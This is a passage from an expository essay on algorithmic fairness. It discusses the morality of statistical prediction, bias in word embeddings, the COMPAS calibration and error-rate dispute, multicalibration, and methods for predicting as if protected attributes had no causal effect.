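Even if the attendants had worn no uniforms and race had been the best evidence available, Franklin could still have objected to the reason it was such good evidence. Deery and Bailey quote the philosopher Rima Basu, who describes a setting where skin colour is a good indicator that someone is staff "because of historical patterns of discrimination". Clubs that refused Black members and hired Black waiters created this correlation themselves. When a guest takes a Black member for a waiter, that exclusion harms the member further, even though the guest has estimated the odds correctly.

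This objection rests on the moral premise that people should not suffer again because of an injustice that they or their group have already suffered. The women's complaint in *Manhart* was different because it did not depend on claiming that injustice had made them live longer.

A statistic that results from injustice can still be true, and people may need it to address the injustice. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) contrast two uses of the same gender associations in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, an earlier draft of the study with the 0.90 correlation. The associations would be harmful in software that judges job applicants, but a historian would need them to infer from old job advertisements whether men or women did the work.

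If bad housing has caused more asthma in one neighbourhood, a health service that wants to send more nurses there needs to know the true rate. If it instead used the rate expected with decent housing, it would send too few. An insurer could use the same true rate to charge residents more, which would add to the injustice. The fact that a statistic results from injustice is therefore a reason not to use it to impose burdens, but often a reason to insist on using it when distributing help.

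### Predictions that keep a pattern going

A prediction can also contribute to the pattern it describes. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine someone searching for a computer science doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, whose directory had 127 nearly identical student pages. An embedding improves the search by placing "graduate research assistant" close to "PhD student", but it also places computing terms closer to men's names than to women's. If two pages differ only in the names John and Mary, John's page will rank higher, which makes women in the field harder to find.

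This objection is good only if people act on the output and their actions preserve or widen the gap. Both claims are empirical, and the search example is hypothetical, so it shows how the harm could happen but not that it does. The size of this feedback will vary a lot between uses.

Software can also exaggerate a pattern before anyone acts on it. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tested Google Translate on their 50 occupations, using Turkish sentences with a gender-neutral pronoun. The English translations used "he" for most of the occupations and "she" for about a quarter, and the embedding scores almost perfectly predicted which pronoun each occupation got. As with the 100 stories, always choosing the more likely word can reduce a 40% share of women to 0%. A user who reads many such translations would get a less accurate picture of the workforce than the statistics give.

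One reply is that embeddings merely reflect society, so people should change society and leave the embeddings alone. Bolukbasi and colleagues answer that less biased software could contribute slightly to that change and should at least not make matters worse. This seems right, though it gives designers less guidance than it appears to. An accurate model is enough to avoid exaggerating society's biases, but someone has to decide which change would be good before designers can try to contribute to it.

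### Beliefs that wrong people

Some philosophers think that a belief can wrong someone even if nobody acts on it. In *Doxastic Wronging* (2019), Basu and Mark Schroeder describe an alcoholic who has been sober for eight months. He gets through a reception without drinking, but another guest spills wine on his sleeve. At home his wife smells the wine, and he can see she thinks he has started drinking again. Her evidence is good, but he still seems to have a complaint against her. Similarly, Franklin might have had a complaint against a guest who took him for a servant but said nothing.

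This objection holds only if people have duties to one another about what they believe as well as what they do. Such duties might seem to imply that people should sometimes ignore their evidence. Moral encroachment, the view that how much evidence a belief needs depends partly on what is morally at stake, is meant to avoid this implication. For example, a guest may need little evidence to conclude that a man in the hall is left-handed, but much more to conclude that he is there to serve her.

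Sarah Moss gives one account of how moral encroachment works in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018). She argues that people forming beliefs about a person often have a moral duty to keep in mind that he may be an exception to the statistics. A guest who keeps this possibility in mind, and cannot rule it out, does not know that the man is staff. Moss applies the same reasoning to beliefs about probabilities, so the guest may not even know that he is probably staff. This extension matters for learned models because they usually output probabilities. Without it, moral encroachment could rule out the conclusion "he is staff" but not a 90% probability that he is.

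Evidentialists reject this approach. Feldman and Conee's *Evidentialism* (1985) holds that a belief is justified if it fits the evidence a person has, whatever the moral stakes. An evidentialist can say that the guest was entitled to think it 90% likely that a Black man was staff if race was all she had to go on, but that she wronged him by giving him an order when she could have looked for a uniform or asked. An evidentialist can also distinguish thinking something very probable from concluding that it is true. A lottery ticket with one chance in a million will almost certainly lose, but many philosophers deny that its owner knows it will.

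The alcoholic's wife is a harder case for evidentialists, because she has done nothing. They could say that she has hurt her husband without wronging him, or that she wronged him earlier by failing to trust him. In *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* (2018), Georgi Gardiner also argues that such beliefs can be morally bad because of the wider understanding they belong to, even though they need no more evidence than they otherwise would. For example, two guests at a club might both think that a Black man there is probably staff, but one knows why the club has so few Black members, while the other thinks that Black people are suited to serving.

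Gendler worries that people cannot easily separate what they believe from how they respond. In a society structured by race, she argues, people who reject racial hierarchy must either ignore the base rates and lose accurate information about the world, or encode them and make an effort to control the resulting associations, which come to mind even where they are irrelevant. Gendler describes both harms as epistemic, meaning that they affect knowledge and reasoning. But encoding the base rates is also morally harmful if it makes a guest more likely to hand her coat check to a member.

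The dilemma is less severe for simple software. An engineer can store a base rate in a table and keep it from affecting a particular calculation. That calculation loses some accuracy, but the base rate remains available for other calculations. This is harder with an embedding, where associations with gender are spread across the numbers that represent thousands of words.

A model also probably doesn't have the kind of beliefs that could wrong anyone. A recovering alcoholic expects his wife to trust him, but he has no such relationship with a program that scores him. If anyone wrongs him, it is more plausibly the people who draw a conclusion about him from the score.

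### Better descriptions and different targets

To separate the objections, suppose that a model predicted the right quantity as accurately as the available evidence allowed.

| Objection | What the better model would fix | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| The record is a poor stand-in | The whole problem | Nothing |
| The prediction judges a person by a group | Mistakes from ignoring individual evidence, such as a uniform | The use of sex or race where it still helps to predict |
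| Injustice produced the statistic | Nothing, if the statistic was already correct | Further burdens on people who have suffered the injustice |
| Acting on the prediction keeps the pattern going | Exaggeration, such as "he" for every mostly male occupation | The effects of an accurate prediction |
| The belief wrongs the person | Beliefs that rest on careless guesses | The claim that good statistical evidence is not enough |

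Only the objection about the record could be fully met by a better descriptive model. The others would remain even if the model were perfectly accurate, so they require a normative standard somewhere. That standard can apply to how a prediction is used rather than to the prediction itself. In *Manhart*, the Supreme Court said that its ruling did not stop insurers from considering the make-up of an employer's workforce when estimating the cost of a pension plan. An insurer could still predict that women would live longer, as long as the employer did not charge women more because of it.

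Bolukbasi and colleagues instead changed the embedding. They found the direction in which "she" differs from "he", "woman" from "man" and so on, and removed that component from words they thought should be neutral, such as "nurse". Before the change, 19% of the embedding's top 150 "she" and "he" analogies were judged stereotyped by at least half of the crowd workers. Afterwards 6% were, and scores on three standard tests of word meaning hardly changed. But those tests did not measure how well the embedding reflected the workforce. The changed embedding places "nurse" exactly as close to "she" as to "he", so it has lost most of what correlated with women's share of each occupation.

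Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend the neutral version for most purposes, but say the original could provide useful statistics in some applications. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues are sceptical, partly because ideas of prejudice vary between cultures and change over time. They write that "eliminating bias is eliminating information". Like Deery and Bailey, they would rather control how a system acts. They propose adding explicit rules about acceptable behaviour, as people do when they learn not to act on a stereotype.

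Gilbert and Mintz (2019), in *Epistemic Therapy for Bias in Automated Decision Making*, object that the repair also built in its designers' own assumptions, because it treats gender as a single contrast between male and female. The designers, Bolukbasi and colleagues, also had to decide which words could keep their gender. They started with 218 words, such as "mother" and "king", and trained a program to extend the list to 6,449. They acknowledge that the choice is subjective and should ideally depend on the application.

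## Why calibration does not settle fairness

A model can be calibrated for each of two groups and still make very different mistakes about them. In 2016 this led to a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and used public records to find who was arrested again in the following two years. The counts below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which treated any score above "low" as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend.

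| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |

The false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom COMPAS flags, was 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. The false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom it fails to flag, was 28% for Black defendants and 48% for white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

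Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, pointed to a different measure, the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who reoffend. It was similar for the two groups, at 63% and 59%. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, analysed the same data and found that COMPAS was also approximately calibrated for both groups.

ProPublica made a mistake in preparing the data. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the dataset contained too large a share of reoffenders, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake affects the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the gap that ProPublica reported remains after the correction.

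### Why the error rates differ

Chouldechova showed that the two sides' numbers are linked. For a group of N people with base rate p, let PPV be the positive predictive value, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate.

In this group pN people reoffend, and the tool flags a share 1 − FNR of them, so it correctly flags (1 − FNR)pN people. For each person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people by mistake. (If PPV is 0.8, that is one mistake for every four correct flags.) Multiplying these gives the number of false positives. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives

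FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose two groups have 1,000 members each, and half of one group reoffends but only a fifth of the other. The tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.3 in both groups.

| | 50% group | 20% group |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 350 | 140 |
| Of these, missed | 150 | 60 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
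| Of these, flagged by mistake | 87.5 | 35 |
| False positive rate | 17.5% | 4.4% |

(The half person is an average over many such groups.) Someone who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged if they are in the 50% group. That group has more reoffenders, so the tool flags more people and makes more false flags, which are spread over fewer people who would not reoffend.

In general, if two groups have different base rates but the same PPV, they cannot also have both the same FPR and the same FNR. An exception is when PPV is 1, because then nobody is flagged by mistake and FPR is zero in both groups.

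Chouldechova describes three ways to retune a tool, and the example shows the effect of each. One is to keep the positive predictive value at 0.8 and lower the false positive rate to 4.4% for the group with a 50% reoffending rate. The tool would then miss 82.5% of that group's reoffenders, up from 30%. With the Broward data, a similar change would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants from 28% to about 70%.

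Raising the 20% group's FPR to 17.5% instead would be impossible at a PPV of 0.8. Even if the tool flagged all 200 reoffenders in that group, it would wrongly flag only 50 of the other 800, an FPR of 6.25%.

Chouldechova's remaining options are to accept unequal false positive rates, as in the table, or to let PPV differ. If the tool flagged 140 reoffenders and 140 non-reoffenders in the 20% group, both error rates would match those of the 50% group. But the tool would flag 105 more non-reoffenders, and people flagged in the 20% group would have a 50% risk of reoffending, compared with 80% in the other group. Chouldechova thinks unequal PPVs may sometimes be the best choice, and a court could produce them by setting a different threshold for each group.

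### The same conflict for scores

A flag is a crude summary of risk. In the example, 27% of the unflagged people in the 50% group reoffend, compared with 7% in the 20% group. To see whether a finer score would remove the problem, suppose the tool gives everyone a risk of 0.8, 0.4 or 0, and the court flags only those at 0.8.

| Score | 50% group | 20% group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 437.5 people | 175 people |
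| 0.4 | 375 people | 150 people |
| 0 | 187.5 people | 675 people |

If the scores are calibrated in both groups, they produce the head counts given earlier. People who reoffend have an average score of 0.68 in each group. People who do not reoffend have an average score of 0.32 in the 50% group and 0.08 in the 20% group.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved that a risk score can meet three conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. The conditions are that the score is calibrated within each group, that reoffenders have the same average score in each group, and that people who do not reoffend also have the same average score in each group.

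A short calculation shows why. Let x be the average score of reoffenders and y the average score of everyone else, and suppose that both are the same in the two groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which gives

y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x).

If p differs between the groups, y must differ too, unless x is 1, in which case y is 0 and the tool predicts perfectly. The argument does not depend on where the scores come from, so it also applies to a judge who estimates risks by hand. Equal base rates would remove the conflict, which is one attraction of predicting as if the world were fair.

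Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only in cases close to one of the two exceptions. Recent work gives simpler measures of how close. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, consider scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole. They add up the miscalibration between groups and the two gaps in average scores, giving more weight to places where the groups overlap. The total always equals

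mean squared error × (the group's share of reoffenders − its share of everyone else).

In the example, the mean squared error is 0.112. The 50% group makes up 71% of the reoffenders and 38% of the others, so the total is 0.112 × (0.71 − 0.38), or about 0.037, all of it from the gap among people who do not reoffend. Halving the mean squared error would halve the total. But opposite gaps can cancel, so a small total does not guarantee that each gap is small.

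Elzayn and Goldin's experiments suggest that many techniques for making models fairer mostly reduce one gap while increasing another, and that those that reduce accuracy tend to increase the total gap. Elzayn and Goldin also show that the conflict need not arise when the outcome is a quantity, such as income, rather than a yes or no. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about yes-or-no outcomes and gives a lower limit on the gaps, which grows with both the difference in base rates and the score's average error.

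Better prediction therefore helps, but more training on the same data may not. *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning*, by Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, shows that ordinary training often produces calibration within groups even when no constraint requires it. As the score approaches the best one available, it departs further from equal error rates. These results are compatible because training can remove miscalibration without supplying the information needed to distinguish people who will reoffend from those who will not.

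### Is the conflict moral?

The theorems show that several quantities cannot all be equal across groups. This is a moral conflict only if fairness requires each of them to be equal, which algebra cannot establish. Kleinberg and colleagues make no recommendation, and Chouldechova describes fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

The case for equal false positive rates is based on how errors affect defendants. ProPublica replied to Northpointe that a test which serves judges well can look very different to the people it wrongly classifies. If each flag adds 100 days in custody, people in the example who would not reoffend lose an average of 17.5 days in the 50% group and 4.4 days in the 20% group. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari hold that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm. If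 future crime is what justifies custody, the gap is unfair under this principle, because people who will not reoffend should face the same chance of custody whatever their group.

How bad a gap in error rates is depends on what happens to the people flagged. Chouldechova notes that some risk scores are used to direct help, in which case a higher false positive rate means more people get help they did not need. The reoffenders the tool misses would then have the stronger complaint, because they go without help.

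A group's false positive rate can also fall without anyone losing a flag. Suppose the police arrest another 1,500 harmless people from the 50% group and the tool correctly gives each a score of 0. The group now has 2,000 people who will not reoffend, and 87.5 of them are still flagged, so its false positive rate falls to 4.4%. The groups' rates are now equal, but only because the police arrested 1,500 people needlessly.

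So a gap in false positive rates is not enough to show that a tool mistreats anyone. But the 87.5 people still bear a burden, and a court that detains them needs a justification. Calibration is only part of that justification, because it does not determine how many mistaken detentions are acceptable for each correct one.

### Coins in two rooms

Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) argues that most of the conflict is merely arithmetical. Hedden imagines that people receive coins at random, each labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and are then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm predicts whose coin will land heads. It uses the number on each person's coin as their score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. No algorithm could do better, and this one ignores which room people are in, so Hedden considers it perfectly fair.

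Suppose that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 marked 0.75, 8 marked 0.125 | 10 marked 0.6, 10 marked 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| All predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |

The scores are calibrated in both rooms, but they violate the other ten statistical criteria that Hedden examines, even though the base rates are equal. The algorithm makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there have closer to a 50% chance of landing heads. If the algorithm is fair, none of those ten criteria is necessary for fairness.

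Once someone turns calibrated scores into yes-or-no decisions, calibration guarantees neither ProPublica's fairness criterion nor Northpointe's, which is equal positive predictive value. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) offers a way to make such decisions that satisfies Northpointe's criterion. If the scores are slightly miscalibrated, the groups' positive predictive values differ by at most twice the largest calibration error.

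Hedden's conclusion concerns only unfairness to individuals because of their group. Hedden accepts that unequal error rates may be evidence of such unfairness, that calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness, and that an injustice may lie in society or in how officials use a prediction. *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, a handout for a 2023 talk, disagrees about where to look for injustice, and argues that predictive models must themselves meet standards of justice, separate from those for the decisions people make with them.

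Calibration can even require the use of group membership. In a variation of the coin example, the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that the coins of people in room A have a 0.1 chance of heads and those of people in room B a 0.3 chance. Scores can then be calibrated in both rooms only if they depend on the person's room. Hedden would rather give up the rule against using group membership than calibration. Applied to sex and longevity, this view would favour the estimates that the Los Angeles pension fund used, though not necessarily its decision to charge women more.

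### Replies to Hedden

Real predictions rarely start from a known probability. *People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) points out that the probability written on a coin describes that coin alone, whereas a recidivism score is based on what other people did. Nobody can release the same defendant a thousand times and count how often he reoffends. The paper argues that predicting from other people's data conflicts with a person's claim to be treated as an individual, so fairness may require more of such predictions, perhaps a limit on unequal errors.

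Hedden partly anticipates this by replacing the coins with predictions about loans or crime and again assigning people to rooms at random. But in that version he assumes that each person's score is the right probability for that person. Viganò and colleagues' reply is strongest against this assumption. It shows that the coin case does not settle what fairness requires of a tool like COMPAS, but showing that fairness requires equal error rates would take a further argument.

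Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes the usual reason for favouring calibration, that it makes a score mean the same thing for members of different groups. Everyone belongs to many groups, and a score can be calibrated across some groupings but not others. In Hu's example, eight equally large groups, divided by race, age and sex, all have a score of 8, meaning an 80% risk. The score is calibrated by race, by age and by the two combined, but not by sex, since 92.5% of the men with this score have the outcome and only 67.5% of the women.

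Emily, a white woman of 20, is one of the people with this score. Her risk is 80% based on her race or her age alone, 67.5% based on her sex alone, and 70% based on all three. Philosophers call the problem of how to choose between such figures the reference class problem. Calibration by race does not solve it, so a judge cannot rely on calibration to know what Emily's score means for her. Hu argues that the problem also affects other group criteria, so this objection weakens the case for calibration without strengthening the case for equal error rates.

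Others doubt that fairness always requires calibration. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, describe one case where uncalibrated scores make a group worse off and so discriminate against it, and another where they make nobody worse off and do not discriminate. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that people do not ordinarily think a lack of calibration makes hiring unfairly biased, and sees no good reason to judge algorithms differently.

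The theorems are less of an obstacle if calibration can be relaxed. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart 2024) proposes a weaker condition that keeps some of calibration's appeal and is compatible with equal error rates even in nontrivial cases. But a weaker condition permits scores that calibration would rule out, so anyone who wants the scores to be accurate descriptions would still need a reason to accept it.

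### Calibrated scores that discriminate

A score can also be calibrated because its designers threw information away. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes a hypothetical bank that wants to refuse Black applicants without appearing to discriminate. The bank estimates risk from postcodes and ignores everything else it knows.

Suppose 100 Black applicants live in one postcode and 100 white applicants in another, and the bank lends to anyone whose risk of default is 20% or less.

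| Applicants | True risk | Score from postcode alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 Black applicants with steady incomes | 10% | 30% | Refused |
| 50 Black applicants with unsteady incomes | 50% | 30% | Refused |
| 80 white applicants with steady incomes | 10% | 15% | Loan |
| 20 white applicants with unsteady incomes | 35% | 15% | Loan |

The scores are calibrated because 30% of the applicants who score 30% would default, as would 15% of those who score 15%. But the bank refuses 50 Black applicants who are less likely to default than 20 of the white applicants it accepts. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that this resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods.

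The same trick can also keep dangerous defendants out of jail, if white defendants have a fairly low average risk and a tool gives all of them a score near that average. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (2019) describes a calibrated predictor that gives everyone in one group the same score because it cannot tell them apart. A lender that has collected little useful data on a minority could produce such a score by accident.

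This objection does not require a normative target for the score. The bank could have made more accurate estimates by using income. How much to spend on better information about each group is a separate question, because the answer affects who benefits from accurate estimates.

### Multicalibration

Multicalibration is a stricter descriptive standard. It requires a score to be calibrated, within a chosen margin of error, in every group on a list, and the groups may overlap. If the list includes Black applicants with steady incomes, the bank's postcode score fails, because those applicants have a score of 30% but a default rate of 10%.

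A developer can reach the standard by repeated correction. She looks for a group and a score at which the actual rate differs from the score by more than the margin, changes those people's scores to the actual rate, and searches again. One correction may not be enough. In Hu's example, moving all the men to 92.5% makes the score too high for the Black men, 90% of whom have the outcome, and too low for the white men, 95% of whom have it. Each correction reduces the squared error, so the process eventually ends.

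*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proved that multicalibration is feasible for any collection of sufficiently large groups, with a predictor that need be only slightly more complex than a description of the groups. Multicalibration improves considerably on checking calibration for two races separately, and it usually makes the score more accurate.

Someone still has to choose which groups to list. The list cannot include every possible group, because for any imperfect score one can define a group made up only of people it is wrong about. Some groups may also be too small for a reliable estimate. Hu therefore thinks multicalibration makes progress only as far as it comes closer to solving the reference class problem, and it cannot guarantee that a score means the same thing for any two people.

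The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues still applies to a multicalibrated score. If the score is calibrated for two groups with different base rates and prediction is imperfect, the groups must differ in the average score of reoffenders, of non-reoffenders, or of both. Multicalibration makes the description more detailed, but it does not determine how the burden of errors should be divided.

Calibration also compares scores only with the recorded outcome, which may not be the outcome that matters. Evaluations of COMPAS use new arrests to measure reoffending, although courts care about new crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that the police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so some of the people in the Broward data with no new arrest had probably reoffended. If the police catch a larger share of offenders from one group than from another, a score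 can be multicalibrated for arrests and still be wrong about how much the groups differ in reoffending.

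## Predicting as if the world were fair

Even a model that accurately predicted crimes rather than arrests could reflect an injustice that drew some people into crime. Some researchers therefore want models to predict what would happen in an imagined fair world, where a protected attribute has no unjust effect on the outcome. A prediction that is right about the fair world can still be wrong about the real one, where the error affects people.

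### What the data record and what matters

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, separate the qualities a decision-maker cares about from the measurements she has. A university may want students who persevere, for example, but nobody can observe perseverance directly. The university sees only their answers to a questionnaire about it, and has to assume something about how those answers relate to the quality itself.

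One possible assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the measurements closely reflect the qualities they are meant to capture. Another, "we're all equal", is that these qualities have nearly the same distribution in every group, so any large gap in the measurements must come from how the qualities were measured. Friedler and colleagues cite evidence that the verbal questions in the SAT, an American admissions test, work differently for African American students, which is a reason to doubt the first assumption, at least for this test.

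If the university assumes its measurements are trustworthy, it should treat applicants with similar scores similarly, but if it assumes the groups are equal underneath, it should accept the same share of each. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that fairness to individuals and fairness to groups seem to conflict mainly because their supporters make different assumptions of this sort.

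Both assumptions can be false at once. Suppose one group's true average ability is 60 and another's is 50, but a biased test gives the second group an average of 40. The true gap is 10 points, the measured gap is 20, and "we're all equal" implies a gap of zero. A university will wrong the second group if it trusts the test, and the first if it admits equal shares of both groups. Friedler and colleagues recognise this possibility, but expect people who suspect a biased test to assume equality anyway because they don't know the true gap.

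"We're all equal" has a second reading. The groups may really differ, but the university should treat them as equal because the difference comes from things outside people's control, such as the quality of their neighbourhood school. Friedler and colleagues use one axiom for both readings because the mathematics is the same, but the choice of reading matters for prediction. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) considers a group whose members are much more likely to be arrested for the same crime. If the groups actually reoffend at the same rate, correcting for the arrests makes the prediction more accurate, and the target is still descriptive. If bad schools have led more members of one group to reoffend, treating the groups as equal is a normative choice, and the predictions will be wrong about what people do.

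Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell drew a related distinction in 2021 between "bias-preserving" and "bias-transforming" approaches to fairness. *Privilege Scores* (Bothmann, Boustani and colleagues, 2025) summarises bias-preserving approaches as treating the status quo as neutral and balancing a model's error rates across groups, and bias-transforming approaches as treating the status quo as unjust and trying to correct it. ProPublica's demand for equal false positive rates fits the first description, because it counts errors against the records, and predicting for a fair world fits the second.

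### Removing the effects of a protected attribute

Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022) describe how to construct such a world in *What Is Fairness?*. They start from Aristotle's principle that one should treat equals equally and unequals unequally. Which people count as equals depends on the task, and a society can decide that two people who differ only because of a protected attribute are equals. The relevant probability is then the one each person would have in a "fictitious, normatively desired" world, where the protected attribute has no causal effect on the outcome.

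The construction needs a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. Bothmann and colleagues illustrate it with the COMPAS data. The outcome is whether a defendant reoffends within two years, and the protected attribute is ethnicity, coded as white or non-white. Arrows run from ethnicity to the number of prior offences, to the severity of the charge and to reoffending itself. Age and gender have arrows of their own, and prior offences and the charge also affect reoffending. To get the fair world, one deletes every arrow that starts at ethnicity and keeps the rest.

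In the fair world, a long record can still raise a defendant's risk, but his ethnicity no longer lengthens his record. Deleting ethnicity from the data would not remove that influence. This approach also differs from counterfactual fairness, a well-known standard under which a prediction should stay the same if the person belonged to another group and the real world's causes were unchanged. The fair world instead keeps the defendant's ethnicity the same and removes its influence.

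Nobody has data from the fair world, so Bothmann and colleagues approximate it by changing real data, which they call warping. They find the percentile of a non-white defendant's number of prior offences among non-white defendants of a similar age, then replace that number with the one at the same percentile among comparable white defendants. They make similar adjustments to the severity of the charge and to whether the defendant reoffended. They leave white defendants' data unchanged. They then train an ordinary model on the combined data, and warp each new non-white defendant's record before the model scores it.

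For defendants held out of training, the average predicted risk fell by 9.2 percentage points for non-white defendants and by half a point for white ones, though it rose for 24% of the non-white defendants. The biggest fall, from 83% to 30%, was for a 63-year-old man with 23 prior offences. Warping cut his prior offences to 15, which alone would have lowered his predicted risk to about 60% under the original model. The rest of the fall came from the new model, which gives each prior offence a third of its former weight.

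The new model also lowered the predicted risk of a 50-year-old white woman with 30 prior offences from 94% to 53%. Warping does not change white defendants' records or outcomes, so her true risk should be the same in both worlds, and at least one prediction must be far off. Bothmann and colleagues present the experiment only as an illustration, using a simplified graph, and it does not measure how much ethnicity affected anyone's risk.

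### Mortgage applications in Wisconsin

Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, tested whether the common fairness criteria agree in a fair world. They simulated credit applications 25 times, each with a "real" version in which the protected attribute affected the outcome and a fair version in which it did not. This let them compare the fair world with two approximations of it, produced by warping and by fairadapt, a related method that also preserves people's ranks. In the simulated real world, the groups' false positive rates differed by about 22 percentage points. No criterion showed a gap above 1.3 points in the fair version or above 3.6 points in the approximations.

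They then took 83,808 home-loan applications from Black and non-Hispanic white borrowers in Wisconsin in 2022. Lenders had approved 67.9% of the white applicants and 48.6% of the Black applicants. The table shows the gaps between the two groups, in percentage points, for models that predicted approval.

| Gap between groups | Real data | fairadapt | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share predicted to get a loan | 19.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
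| False positive rate | 16.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| False negative rate | 17.7 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Positive predictive value | 10.9 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

The models were about equally good at ranking approved applications above refused ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.716 on the real data, 0.712 with fairadapt and 0.713 with warping. But the last two scores are based on the altered approvals, so they don't measure how well those models would predict real approvals.

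All of this is consistent with the impossibility theorems, which make an exception for groups with equal base rates. Leininger and colleagues point out that the fair world has equal base rates by design. They add that one can justify this by presuming that discrimination and biased data account for the whole real difference. The criteria agree only when one checks the predictions against fair-world outcomes. If one checks them against real outcomes, with unequal base rates, the theorems apply again. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, take the theorems to confirm that we don't live in an ideal world. A decision-maker controls only her own predictions and cannot end every disparity by changing them.

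Small gaps don't show that the researchers found the right fair world either. Shuffling the applicants' races at random would also produce two groups with nearly equal results on every row of the table. Removing the effect of race also doesn't determine how many people should get loans. Warping moved Black applicants' data towards the white distribution. Leininger and colleagues note that moving white applicants' data towards the Black distribution would remove the effect too, but the approval rate would then be nearer 49% than 68%.

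The Wisconsin models also predicted approval, which lenders control. A bank that learns how it would have decided without the influence of race can decide that way, but it can't do the same with repayment, which it doesn't control.

### A loan that loses money

Suppose a borrower has a 60% chance of repaying a loan. In a fair world, where her parents had not faced discrimination, her family would have the savings to carry her through a bad year, and her chance would be 80%. The lender earns $100 on each repaid loan and loses $300 on each default, so it breaks even when 75% of borrowers repay. If it uses the fair-world figure, it will lend to her and others like her.

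| 100 such loans | What the fair-world score implies | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who repay | 80 | 60 |
| Borrowers who default | 20 | 40 |
| Lender's profit or loss | $2,000 profit | $6,000 loss |

The score may be exactly right about the fair world, but 40 of the borrowers still default. If the lender refuses all 100 instead, they go without loans because of the old injustice, including the 60 who would have repaid. If it lends and absorbs the loss, its owners pay. It could pass the loss on to 1,000 other customers at $6 each, though some of them may be just as poor and no more to blame. Charging the 100 borrowers a higher interest rate would shift the loss back to the people the score was meant to help. Or the government could cover the $6,000 from taxes.

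The case for making the lender pay is strong if the lender caused the injustice, for instance by refusing loans to the borrowers' parents because of their race, and much weaker otherwise. Fazelpour and Lipton observe that measures of disparity don't show who discriminated or what the present decision-maker owes. For example, if a protected attribute affects education and education affects hiring, the attribute's total effect on hiring doesn't show how much of it the employer caused.

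Bothmann and colleagues' own reasoning suggests that taxpayers should bear the loss. In their COMPAS example, society decides to take responsibility for the effects of ethnicity off the individual and bear it collectively. A public guarantee for the 100 loans would do that, unlike a rule that leaves one bank with the loss. But the government would need the 60% figure to budget for the guarantee.

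The answer changes if the 60% comes from bad records. Perhaps the credit bureau has missed years of punctual rent payments and the borrower's real chance of repaying is 80%. Then only 20 of the 100 would default, and the lender would make its $2,000. A lender can't tell from a gap between groups in the data which situation it is in, so it has to find out before it relies on the 80% figure.

### Disputes over the graph

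The prediction for a fair world depends on which arrows someone draws in a causal diagram and which of those they delete. *Privilege Scores* describes a fictional mortgage applicant, Amina, to whom a bank's model gives a 30% chance of repaying. In a world where gender had no effect, the figure would be 97%. Of the 67-point difference, 25 points come from her not having a degree in science or technology, 12 come from her not having a leadership role, and the other 30 come from neither of these.

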